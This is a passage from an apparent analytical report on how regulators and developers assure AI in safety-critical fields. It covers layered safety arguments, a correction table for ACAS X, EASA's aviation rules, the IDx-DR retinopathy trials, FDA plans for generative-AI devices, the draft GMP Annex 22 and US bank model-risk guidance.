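Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to confirm that failures are independent. To support the multiplied figure, the developer would have to show that the second layer misses at most one in 1,000 of the first layer's failures. By the rule of three, this takes about 3,000 failures of the first layer, with the second catching every one. Because the first layer fails only once in 1,000 demands, collecting those failures takes about three million demands, as many as testing the combined system directly.

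A smaller test still has some value. If the second layer catches 60 out of 60 failures of the first layer, which would take about 60,000 demands to collect, it probably misses no more than 5% of the first layer's failures. If the first layer's failure rate is known, the pair then fails at most about once in 20,000 demands. That is far better than either layer alone, but still 50 times worse than one in a million.

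Developers can make shared failures less likely by giving the layers different sensors and training data. But some situations are hard for any system. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in San Francisco in which a car driven by a human threw a pedestrian under a self-driving taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. They doubt any test set would have included such a case.

### Correcting a network with a table

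In a few tasks, engineers can check a neural network's answer to every input on a fixed list. ACAS X, a new generation of collision-avoidance software, chooses its advice to pilots from a table computed in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) explains that one part of this table still takes up more than two gigabytes after engineers have cut it by a factor of about 180. A current flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can store an approximation of the table in far less space, but a wrong answer could steer an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

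Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center compare the network's answer with the table at every entry and save the corrections in a second, much smaller table. In flight, the software checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds no correction there. A network that is right on 97% of entries would be useless alone, but with its corrections it reproduces the original table exactly. In simplified test versions, this cut the size by a factor of almost 1,000 for advice on turning and more than 10 for advice on climbing and descending.

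The guarantee covers only the points in the table, and a real aircraft will usually be somewhere between them. An earlier version of the method checked whole regions, but only for a single pair of aircraft speeds. The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the test versions. The method also preserves any mistake in the original table. Above all, it needs a correct answer for every possible input, which engineers have for this table but not for photographs of runways or bank statements.

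### EASA's proposed rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI across aviation. The rules build on a 2024 concept paper, which EASA says is not yet definitive guidance. In November 2025 the agency published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and is partly a response to the EU AI Act.

The concept paper's central idea is "learning assurance". Developers of conventional aircraft software show that their code meets written requirements, but this method doesn't work when a system learns its behaviour from examples. Learning assurance covers the steps developers take to find and correct errors in the learning process. They must show that the training data represents the conditions of use, and that the finished model performs well and remains stable across those conditions.

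Bloomfield and Rushby would count much of this as evidence about the AI itself, which they don't consider enough for strong assurance. EASA is also cautious. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says it will initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and won't allow systems to keep learning in service. The model in the aircraft is therefore the one the developers tested. Developers can update it only through a documented process, and operators must monitor its performance.

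In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) also makes the amount of evidence required depend on how far people rely on the AI. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without that check. Much like the architectural argument, this approach concentrates the evidence on the parts that safety depends on.

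The agency also sorts systems by how they share work with people. A Level 1 system assists a person, for example by suggesting a radio frequency to the pilot. A Level 2 system works with the person and can act automatically under human oversight, so it might change the frequency itself. A Level 3 system may operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

Human factors work involves checking whether the person's role is realistic. EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Developers also have to consider training, alerts, and how the person overrides the system and recovers from a failure, including in abnormal conditions.

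The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that the rules shouldn't appear to give AI even limited authority in safety-critical situations. On a strict reading, this would exclude many Level 2 systems. The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable and wants AI to meet the same standards as other aircraft systems. Its concern about opaque software is reasonable, and the F-16 student's case doesn't refute its position on AI. But the student survived because a machine acted without him, so keeping the final decision with a human isn't always the safest choice.

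The rules are still some way off:

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Machine learning, including deep learning, at Levels 1 and 2 | Published, but not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | AI that learns from data | Comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Comments closed in August 2026 |
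| Second formal proposal | Links the general rules to existing aviation rules | Not published by 10 September 2026 |

The consultation on NPA 2025-07 hasn't yet led to any published changes. In September, Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the agency had not yet published its responses to the comments. The second proposal had not appeared either, although AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) had said to expect it in 2026. The second proposal matters because the first sets out general requirements without fitting them into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from aircraft design to air traffic control.

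The June 2026 draft was the agency's first technical guidance to cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit logic or rules. EASA (2026) calls the draft the last concept paper in its current plan. Issue 02 left language models for later work.

### From the aircraft's conditions to the network's

EASA asks developers to define two sets of operating conditions. The operational domain covers the whole AI-based system, while the operational design domain covers only the part that contains the trained model. (Carmakers use "operational design domain" for the whole system.) Developers have to trace the conditions in one domain to those in the other. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), also from the German Aerospace Center, finds that EASA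 gives developers little guidance on how to do this.

The task is difficult because the same situation has a different description in each domain. A developer might say that a system should prevent collisions between light aircraft near an airport, but the network receives only numbers, such as the distance and direction to the other aircraft, both aircraft's speeds and the time until they are closest. Somebody has to work out which combinations of these numbers can occur near an airport, and how often, so that the training and test data cover them.

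A gap between a network's domain and the domain declared for the whole system can be easy to miss. The simplified system that Christensen and colleagues used to give turning advice assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots. With its correction table, the network gives the right answer at every point in its own domain. If a manufacturer declared the whole system suitable for speeds up to 250 knots, it would have no evidence for most of that range. To find the problem, the manufacturer would have to compare the two domains, because more thorough testing within the network's own domain wouldn't reveal it.

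Werner and colleagues propose defining a neural network's domain in five steps. The developer describes how people will use the system, lists the conditions it will meet, divides it into functions, derives the network's domain from these, and then chooses the network's inputs. They tried the method on a collision-avoidance system and produced a more detailed domain than earlier studies had. More detail should make gaps easier to find, but it doesn't prove that none remain. They also say their method meets only some of EASA's objectives and can't by itself support a complete case for approval.

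### What has been certified

Werner and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems, and they expected a first industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, later that year. Christensen and colleagues cite studies showing that some learned components, including one that recognises runway signs, can fit into conventional development methods up to the middle of aviation's five levels of rigour. These studies show that a developer could produce the required kinds of evidence for such a component, but they don't show that a regulator has approved one. EASA's concept paper includes examples such as visual landing guidance and automatic taxiing, but developers had only partly applied the guidelines to them.

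EASA can still approve individual systems without a general process, because it can use its concept paper in single certification projects. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages the agency's AI programme, said an AI-based system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026. Its operators would continue to assess its safety in service. EASA's paper for the September conference describes the agency's recent work on AI but doesn't mention this approval, so it is unconfirmed whether the system was certified and, if so, on what evidence.

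## Medicine: devices and drug manufacture

Aviation regulators are still writing their rules for AI, but in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first AI system in any field of medicine that makes a diagnosis without a doctor. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the disease that Google's software screened for in Thailand. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office take the photographs, and the result determines whether they refer the patient to an eye specialist. The software gives no result if the photographs aren't good enough, and the trial behind the authorisation measured how often that happened.

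### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with retinopathy, at ten primary care sites in the United States. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

The software first checks the quality of four photographs, two of each eye. If they are inadequate, the operator has up to three attempts to get better ones. If those fail, the operator gives the patient drops that widen the pupils and has up to three more attempts. If those also fail, the final result is "insufficient image quality".

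To establish the right answers, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes with another camera. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's results. The comparison was demanding because the readers' pictures covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's did. The maker of IDx-DR paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and denied the company access to the results until the data were final.

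The software flagged 173 of the 198 people who had more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't, a specificity of 89.5%. The published headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model that adjusts the specificity because the researchers had recruited extra people with high blood sugar to find enough cases. Of the 581 people the software cleared, 25 (4.3%) had more than mild disease. It caught 37 of the 38 people whose sight was in danger.

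An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the wider reference pictures, the novice photographers and a less selectively chosen group of patients.

The listed "superiority endpoint" for sensitivity is 85%, which makes it sound as if the trial proved that the software exceeds 85%. The trial formally tested only whether sensitivity was above 75%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so there is strong evidence that sensitivity exceeds 75%, but not that it exceeds 85%.

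### Counting the people without a result

Of the 852 participants with a reference grade, 33 never got a result from the software. Its coverage was therefore 96.1%. Ten of those 33 people had the disease, and the published sensitivity leaves them out. Their effect on the figures depends on what the clinic does next:

| Treatment of the 33 people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
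| Count every one as a failure | 173/208 = 83.2% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| Refer them all to a specialist | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| Send them all home | 173/208 = 83.2% | 579/644 = 89.9% |

If the clinic refers everyone without a result, it finds a slightly larger share of the disease than the published figure, but makes 23 unnecessary referrals. Sending those patients home instead would miss ten more cases. Even if every refusal is counted as a failure, the lower confidence limit for sensitivity is about 77%, so the trial would still have passed its formal test.

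Another 40 participants had no completed reference grade. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst-case sensitivity of 80.7% and specificity of 89.8% by assuming the software was wrong about all 40.

The researchers' table shows that they excluded 34 of 265 Black participants (12.8%) and 34 of 557 white participants (6.1%) because of missing results. They report that the 73 people excluded, for either reason, did not differ significantly in race from the rest. But in a simple comparison of Black and white participants, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand trials. Differences between the sites or in the rate of cataracts might explain the gap, and the table doesn't separate refusals by the software from missing reference grades.

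### Refusals outside the trial

A German study found far more refusals. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues tested the software on 875 patients at a diabetes hospital between 2020 and 2021 (*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, 2026). Staff couldn't get a full set of images from 92 patients (10.5%), and the software rejected the images of another 228 (26.1%). The other 555 (63.4%) received a result.

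The hospital gave no eye drops and didn't allow staff to retake pictures that the software had rejected. In the American trial, 64.7% of participants completed the software's protocol on the first attempt, close to the German figure of 63%, and nearly a quarter of participants needed eye drops. Much of the difference between 63% and 96% may therefore come from the repeat photographs and eye drops. A clinic that bought the software because of the 96% figure would also need staff time for those steps.

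The comparison is imperfect because the German patients were in hospital, ranged in age from 8 to 92, and included people who had already been treated for retinopathy. Many would fall outside the use that the FDA authorised. The patients who received a result were also younger, with an average age of 46, compared with 61 for those whose images the software rejected. Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than three millimetres received a result.

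Practice seemed to help. The software rejected 46.9% of patients' images on a medical student's first day with the camera and none by the fourth day. After the student took a break of more than six months, it rejected 18.8%. These percentages come from small numbers of patients, but they suggest that a clinic needs to keep its photographers in practice as well as train them.

The software's grades matched the specialists' eye examinations in 54.2% of the patients who received a result. When Hunfeld and colleagues included patients without a result, agreement fell to 34.2%. Most mismatches were overestimates of severity, which lead to unnecessary referrals more often than missed disease. The software underestimated severity in 4.8% of the patients it graded.

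Better photography would probably help this hospital more than a lower standard for image quality, because eye specialists couldn't read most of the rejected images either. The ones they could read made up roughly one in six of the rejected images, or 5.1% of all available images. In the Indian study of Google's system, specialists could read at least a third of the images that the software rejected.

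### Intended use and labelling

FDA authorises a device for a specific intended use, which clinicians can find in the device's labelling. IDx-DR is intended for patients who are at least 22 years old, have diabetes and have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. These limits match the people in the trial, so they work as a declared operational domain.

The software's intended use also limits what a negative result means. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them. It wasn't designed to detect glaucoma, so the six misses aren't errors under its intended use. But a patient who hears that the software found nothing may assume her eyes are healthy and skip an examination that would have found another problem.

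The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker also accepts contractual liability that would otherwise fall on clinicians, and calls this exceptional. The liability gives the company a financial reason to keep the intended use narrow and the quality check strict.

The amount of review before a device reaches the market depends largely on its risk class. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that most AI devices have been in Class II, for moderate risk. Their makers usually have to show, through a process called 510(k), that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route instead, which is how IDx-DR got its authorisation.

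### Change control plans

The FDA reviews a device on the assumption that it will stay largely the same afterward, and a significant change generally requires another submission. This suits a metal implant better than software that its maker retrains every few months. In 2019, the agency proposed letting makers describe future changes in advance, and Congress gave this a legal basis in 2022. Makers do this in a predetermined change control plan, which sets out what they will change and how they will assess each change.

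Suppose the maker of an eye-screening system wants to support a new camera. Its plan could name the camera and require the updated software to flag at least 85% of 200 patients with confirmed disease. If FDA approves the plan and the update passes, the company can release it without another submission. If the company also wants to screen children, it needs a new review because the intended use has changed.

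A plan only works if the test is hard to pass by luck. If an update's true sensitivity is 82%, it has about a 16% chance of reaching 85% in a sample of 200 patients. If the company tries five such updates, each on new patients, there is a 57% chance that at least one will pass. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require a higher score after each failure.

Makers don't yet use these plans for most AI devices. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain authorisation, counted 86 authorisations in the second quarter of 2026 (*Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, 2026), and 12 of the records mentioned a plan. FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI devices only in August 2025, so some makers may have prepared their applications without it.

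### A language model around a fixed calculation

UpDoc, a tool for people with type 2 diabetes, shows how a device can contain a language model and still have narrow limits. Patients speak or type to the tool, and it gives them instructions about their insulin. FDA's database lists it as a drug-dose calculator, cleared on 23 December 2025 with a change control plan. According to McGuireWoods, the company described it in June 2026 as the first software device with language models that communicate directly with patients.

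Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* draws on FDA's decision summary and a company patent to describe a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol. The doctor sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the adjustment rule and the safety limits. Software other than the language model then apparently calculates the dose. Wu proposed the same division of labour in *Never the Number*.

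The design protects patients from a dose made up by the model, but not from every mistake in the conversation. If a patient says that her blood sugar was "one-fifteen" and the model records 150, the tool will calculate the dose from the wrong reading, even though its arithmetic is correct. The tool could reduce this risk by repeating the reading and asking her to confirm it.

In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI (AI that produces new text or images). This appears to conflict with UpDoc's description of its product. The agency may not count a device as generative when the model only handles conversation, but the spokesperson's statement doesn't give the agency's criteria. Either way, FDA has not announced that it has authorised a device in which a language model itself makes the medical judgement.

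### The 2026 discussion paper

FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, describes how the agency might assess such a device. The paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance. It proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether FDA has the legal power to do what it describes. FDA invited comments until 19 October.

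The agency suggests judging risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, and Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four positions on it:

- It provides information without directing an action, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease.
- It directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
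- It acts fully on its own.

The other axis is how serious the consequences would be of relying on a wrong output, so a tool that only gives advice can still be high-risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, while advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation doesn't make it less directive. Advice to patients may also count as riskier than advice to clinicians, because patients are less able to check it.

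A free-form conversation can move along the first axis. A patient might begin by asking what causes chest pain and end by asking whether she can wait until morning. The FDA would therefore assess whole, realistic conversations. It would also count unnecessary escalation as a harm, so a tool couldn't pass by sending everyone to the hospital.

Developers can't yet tell from the axes what evidence to collect. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency doesn't say how much testing each position on them would require, how the positions relate to the existing risk classes, or which tools count as medical devices.

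### Testing competence and then confirming it

IDx-DR accepts four photographs and returns one of three results, so a trial can cover most of what it does, but no trial can cover every conversation a patient might have with a chatbot. Under FDA's proposal, the developer would first test the chatbot on a set of benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical conditions. This is similar to how medical boards assess doctors without testing them on every possible case.

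Innolitics lists ten subjects for the benchmarks, including recognising emergencies, staying within scope, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses, giving consistent answers to reworded questions and serving different groups of patients equally well. False confidence on a disputed medical question and refusing too many legitimate requests would both count as safety failures. The tests would apply to the finished device, with its instructions and safeguards, not just to the underlying model.

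For clinical confirmation, the agency describes five approaches in order of increasing rigour. The last column of this table gives a limitation of each:

| Approach | What the developer does | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Runs the device on past patients' information | The device can't ask those patients a follow-up question |
| Shadow deployment | Runs it alongside normal care and hides its output from staff | How staff would respond to its advice |
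| Standardised patients | Has trained actors talk to it | Complaints that nobody wrote into a script |
| Clinician adjudication | Asks clinicians to judge its handling of real cases | Mistakes that the clinicians would also make |
| Prospective study | Follows patients as they use it | Harms too rare for the size of the study |

Benchmarks and clinical tests complement each other because emergencies are rare. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300 emergencies without a miss to support a claim that the device misses at most 1% of them. If one conversation in 200 involves an emergency, a shadow deployment would need about 60,000 conversations to collect that many. A benchmark can include 300 written emergencies from the start, but real patients may describe their symptoms less clearly than its writers do.

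The comparison with doctors is imperfect because exam results are a better guide to a doctor's ability than to a language model's. People who can answer hard clinical questions can usually handle easier ones, but language models are less predictable, as GPT-4o's scores on two sets of reading questions showed. A model's training data may also have included a public benchmark. According to Innolitics, FDA recognises this problem and also that tests become uninformative once every model scores near the maximum.

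The score a device would need is also unclear. Digital Health Insights reports that the agency suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a "median clinician". The choice matters because a device could outperform a typical family doctor on skin conditions and still do worse than a panel of dermatologists.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, sees little new in the two stages, which she argues amount to verification and validation, the standard steps for checking that a device meets its specifications and its users' needs. In her view, FDA has skipped the earlier question of how a developer should write specifications for a device whose outputs vary.

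### Accepting more uncertainty before release

The paper's most consequential question is whether FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring afterwards (quoted in Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and checking for a decline in performance.

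Innolitics supports the idea, arguing that a study before release examines one version of a device at one time, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. It also says that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. The consultancy's clients would benefit from lower costs, but its argument about versions is sound, especially for a device that depends on another company's model.

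However, monitoring finds a harmful error only after the device has made it. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in five of them. If clinicians review 100 random conversations each day, they will find a dangerous one about every 20 days. By then, the chatbot will have given dangerous advice about 100 times. Reviewers could find dangerous advice sooner by concentrating on conversations that mention serious symptoms, but that works only if the software recognises those symptoms.

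Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for early evidence when errors are mild and common than when they are rare and severe. FDA could use its two axes to make this distinction and accept more uncertainty about a tool that explains rashes than about one that advises on chest pain.

The FDA also might not go through with it. Lenz notes that earlier agency guidance already allows data collected after release to settle some questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept the exchange. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring, but that vendors don't always keep their products working well after the sale.

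A small version of the exchange is already under way in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from the usual authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent. The results, if FDA or the companies publish them, could show whether this kind of monitoring finds problems quickly.

### Files on the underlying models

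Many device makers will build medical devices on another company's foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). They often can't find out what data the model was trained on or when it will change. FDA suggests that the model's developer could send the agency this information in a confidential file, which device makers could cite in their applications without seeing its contents.

A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this with drug manufacture, where the maker of a gel capsule can disclose its ingredients to FDA without revealing them to the drug company. Filing would be voluntary. It would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

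The comparison with capsules works less well for changes, because a drug company can test a delivery of capsules before using it, while a vendor might alter a hosted model without warning. Device makers would need advance notice and the right to keep using the old version while they repeat their tests. The file could record a vendor's promise to give notice, but FDA acknowledges that foundation model developers have little incentive to disclose anything.

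Formal rules may take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance documents came years later. In the meantime, developers may learn more about what the agency will accept from individual decisions, such as the one on UpDoc.

### Annex 22 and AI in drug factories

European regulators have proposed stricter limits on AI in the manufacture of medicines. In July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on a new annex to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules that medicine factories in the EU must follow, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the annex with PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates.

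PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers trained models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A typical example would be a camera system that inspects vials of an injectable drug and rejects those with particles in the liquid. The draft permits such a model only if it doesn't learn during use and always gives the same output for the same input. It states that generative AI and language models should not be used in critical applications. In other applications, a qualified person must be responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

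The draft's provisions on confidence are limited. During testing, manufacturers should log a confidence score for each result "where applicable", but the draft doesn't explicitly extend this to daily production. The model should have a suitable threshold, and manufacturers should consider whether it ought to mark items with very low scores as "undecided". The draft doesn't require the scores to be calibrated or specify what should happen to undecided items.

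The draft also doesn't specify how to count undecided results, which can determine whether a model meets the requirement to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Suppose human inspectors catch 90% of defective vials. In a test with 1,000 defective vials, the model rejects 880, accepts 40 and marks 80 as undecided. Its detection rate is 88% if the undecided vials count as misses, which is too low, but about 96% if they are excluded, which is high enough.

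| How to count the 80 undecided vials | Defective vials caught |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 880/920 = 95.7% |
| Count them as missed | 880/1,000 = 88.0% |
| Send them to inspectors who catch 90% | 952/1,000 = 95.2% |
| Send them to inspectors who catch half of these harder cases | 920/1,000 = 92.0% |

Whether the model passes depends on how undecided vials are counted, much as IDx-DR's sensitivity depends on how patients without a result are counted. The manufacturer should therefore set the counting rule before the test and measure how well its inspectors judge the undecided vials.

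Other parts of the draft are stricter. People who have had access to the test data generally may not help train the model. Manufacturers must monitor whether new inputs still resemble the tested ones, and must document a decision on whether to retest after any change to the model, the surrounding system or the product it inspects. A new glass supplier could therefore lead to a retest even if the software has not changed. If a model has had less testing because it advises a human operator, the manufacturer must also monitor the operator's performance. This at least gives an inspector grounds to ask whether operators are approving whatever the model recommends.

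### Objections to the exclusion of language models

In the consultation, many respondents objected to a ban on particular technologies. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* reports that they wanted regulators to judge each application by its intended use and how critical it is.

The draft's reasoning gives them some support. It excludes language models because their outputs can vary for the same input. But a manufacturer can remove most of that variation by running its own copy of a model with fixed settings, and identical outputs can still be wrong.

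A better argument for the exclusion is that the draft requires manufacturers to describe all common and rare variations in a model's inputs. An engineer can do this reasonably well for photographs of one type of vial under controlled lighting, but it is much harder for free-text reports from factory staff. A rule based on this difficulty would exclude some uses of language models and might permit others, such as sorting short messages into a fixed set of categories.

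GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that EMA is reassessing the exclusion, and the agency scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert advice. In June, European Pharmaceutical Review still expected a final text in 2026 but warned that the date might move. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a software vendor's guide updated on 19 October, still treats the annex as a consultation draft. A factory that now installs a language model for a critical task could have to remove it if the final text keeps the exclusion.

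## Banking: model risk rules and the exclusion of generative AI

European inspectors have proposed barring language models from critical work in drug factories. US bank supervisors have not proposed a similar ban, but when they rewrote their main guidance on checking models in April 2026, they excluded language models from its scope. Maria's bank may use a language model to draft its credit decisions, but it has to work out largely for itself how to test the model.

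### Model risk and validation

Banks have long used statistical models to score borrowers and set prices, so supervisors already have an established way to check them. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. Model risk is the potential for adverse financial consequences when a bank bases decisions on a model's output. If a bank wrongly refuses Maria a loan, this definition of risk covers the bank's lost interest and any legal costs, but not the catering contract she loses.

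An accurate model can still be risky if a bank misapplies it. A score built on salaried employees may predict their repayments well but give misleading results for caterers. The agencies also want banks to consider risks that several models share. If a bank's chat box, statement reader and drafting tool all run on one vendor's model, a single bad update could affect all three.

The amount of checking depends on how much money is at stake and what the bank uses the model for. For a credit score that adds up points for twelve facts about an applicant, a validator first examines conceptual soundness by asking why each fact should predict repayment and whether the developers used suitable data. The validator then compares predictions with outcomes. If the score gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, about 40 should have defaulted, and 70 defaults would be a good reason to rebuild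 it. After launch, the bank keeps monitoring the score in case its customers or the economy change.

All of this needs what the agencies call "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed. Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. If they can't wait, the agencies suggest limiting its use or watching it more closely in the meantime.

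### A language model under the same checks

A language model that drafts credit decisions has no list of twelve facts for the validator to examine. The agencies accept that vendors may withhold their code, data and methods, but they still expect a bank to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance. The bank may be unable to find out what text the vendor trained its model on. Even with a full copy of the model's internal numbers, the bank couldn't readily explain why the model counted the sister's $600 as income.

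Where a model's theory is impractical to evaluate, validators can partly compensate by using measures of interpretability or comparing the model with others. For example, the bank could give the same 300 files to the tool and to its underwriters, then study every disagreement. That would probably expose the mistake about family help, provided some of the files contained family transfers. It wouldn't show how the tool handles kinds of income that don't appear in the files.

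Comparing the tool's decisions with outcomes is difficult for a different reason, which also applies to ordinary credit scores. The bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose the tool approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of those 700 default, a rate of 5%. The bank's repayment records can't show whether the other 300 would also have defaulted at 5%, in which case the tool did no better than a lottery, or at 30%, in which case it was useful.

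The bank could find out by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would have refused. If 18 out of 60 defaulted, the default rate among all the refused applicants would probably be between 20% and 43%, so the tool would clearly have done better than the lottery. At $5,000 per default, the experiment would lose $90,000 and leave 18 people with debts they couldn't repay. Including Maria would also break the bank's own 40% limit.

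A cheaper check is to have a second underwriter review a sample of refusals. Within an hour, she can establish whether refusing Maria followed the policy, but not whether Maria would have defaulted. The first finding is more relevant for a language model used to apply a written policy. The bank would need to test the policy separately.

Monitoring is harder still if the vendor keeps changing the model. Suppose a new version replaces the old one every six months, and it takes a year for enough borrowers to default to show a pattern. The bank will then be two versions ahead, so its repayment records will always be for a model it no longer uses. With an ordinary score that stays in place for five years, the same records would be for a score the bank still uses. Old files with agreed answers help because the bank can rerun them on the day a new version arrives, provided the vendor announces the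 change.

A bank can't fully apply effective challenge to a vendor's model. Its experts may be independent and well qualified, but their standing inside the bank doesn't let them change the model. They can rewrite the instructions, add a check or stop using the tool. The vendor's experts could change the model, but they aren't independent of it.

A language model can still be validated, but the evidence has to come mostly from testing how the whole tool behaves and less from understanding how the model works. The validation therefore depends heavily on the choice of test files.

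### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the new guidance on 17 April. It is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. According to the Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance replaces SR 11-7, which had shaped model risk management since 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds other documents, including a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

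The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. In a footnote, they add that they can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from managing model risk badly.

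Another footnote takes generative and agentic AI out of scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI stay in. The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, unless a statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them. Maria's application could therefore pass through several pieces of software that the guidance treats differently:

| Part of the bank's tool | Within the guidance? | Reason |
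|---|---|---|
| Credit score fitted to past loans | Yes | It uses statistics to produce an estimate |
| Language model that reads statements and drafts the decision | No | It is generative AI |
| Code that compares debt payments with 40% of income | Probably not | It does arithmetic and applies a fixed rule |
| Threshold that sends doubtful files to an underwriter | Unclear | The rule is fixed, but the bank may have set it by statistical testing |

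The last two rows reflect one reading of the definition, and an examiner might read it differently. If this reading is right, the guidance might cover neither a bank's language model nor much of the simple, checkable code that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting around it. It might also exclude checks written in formal logic.

Excluding a rule engine from model risk rules makes sense when it works alone, because programmers can test it directly. But when a language model supplies its inputs, the engine may receive a wrong income figure, so someone has to validate the two together, even if neither counts as a "model" under the rules.

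The bank still has a duty to do so. Under the footnote on generative AI, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the right controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

### For and against the exclusion

The agencies' reason for the exclusion is sound, if limited. They last replaced this guidance after 15 years, and a detailed rule for language models written in April might have been out of date by the end of the year. Applying the existing method to these models could also have produced long validation reports with little evidence in them, because a validator can write at length about a vendor model's conceptual soundness without learning anything about its training data.

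But the guidance consists of general principles that each bank is supposed to adapt to its own risks, and such principles don't go out of date so quickly. Comparing a tool's answers with the right ones is as useful for a language model as for a credit score. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about AI for themselves. Another, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, stresses that they must still face the risks despite the exclusion.

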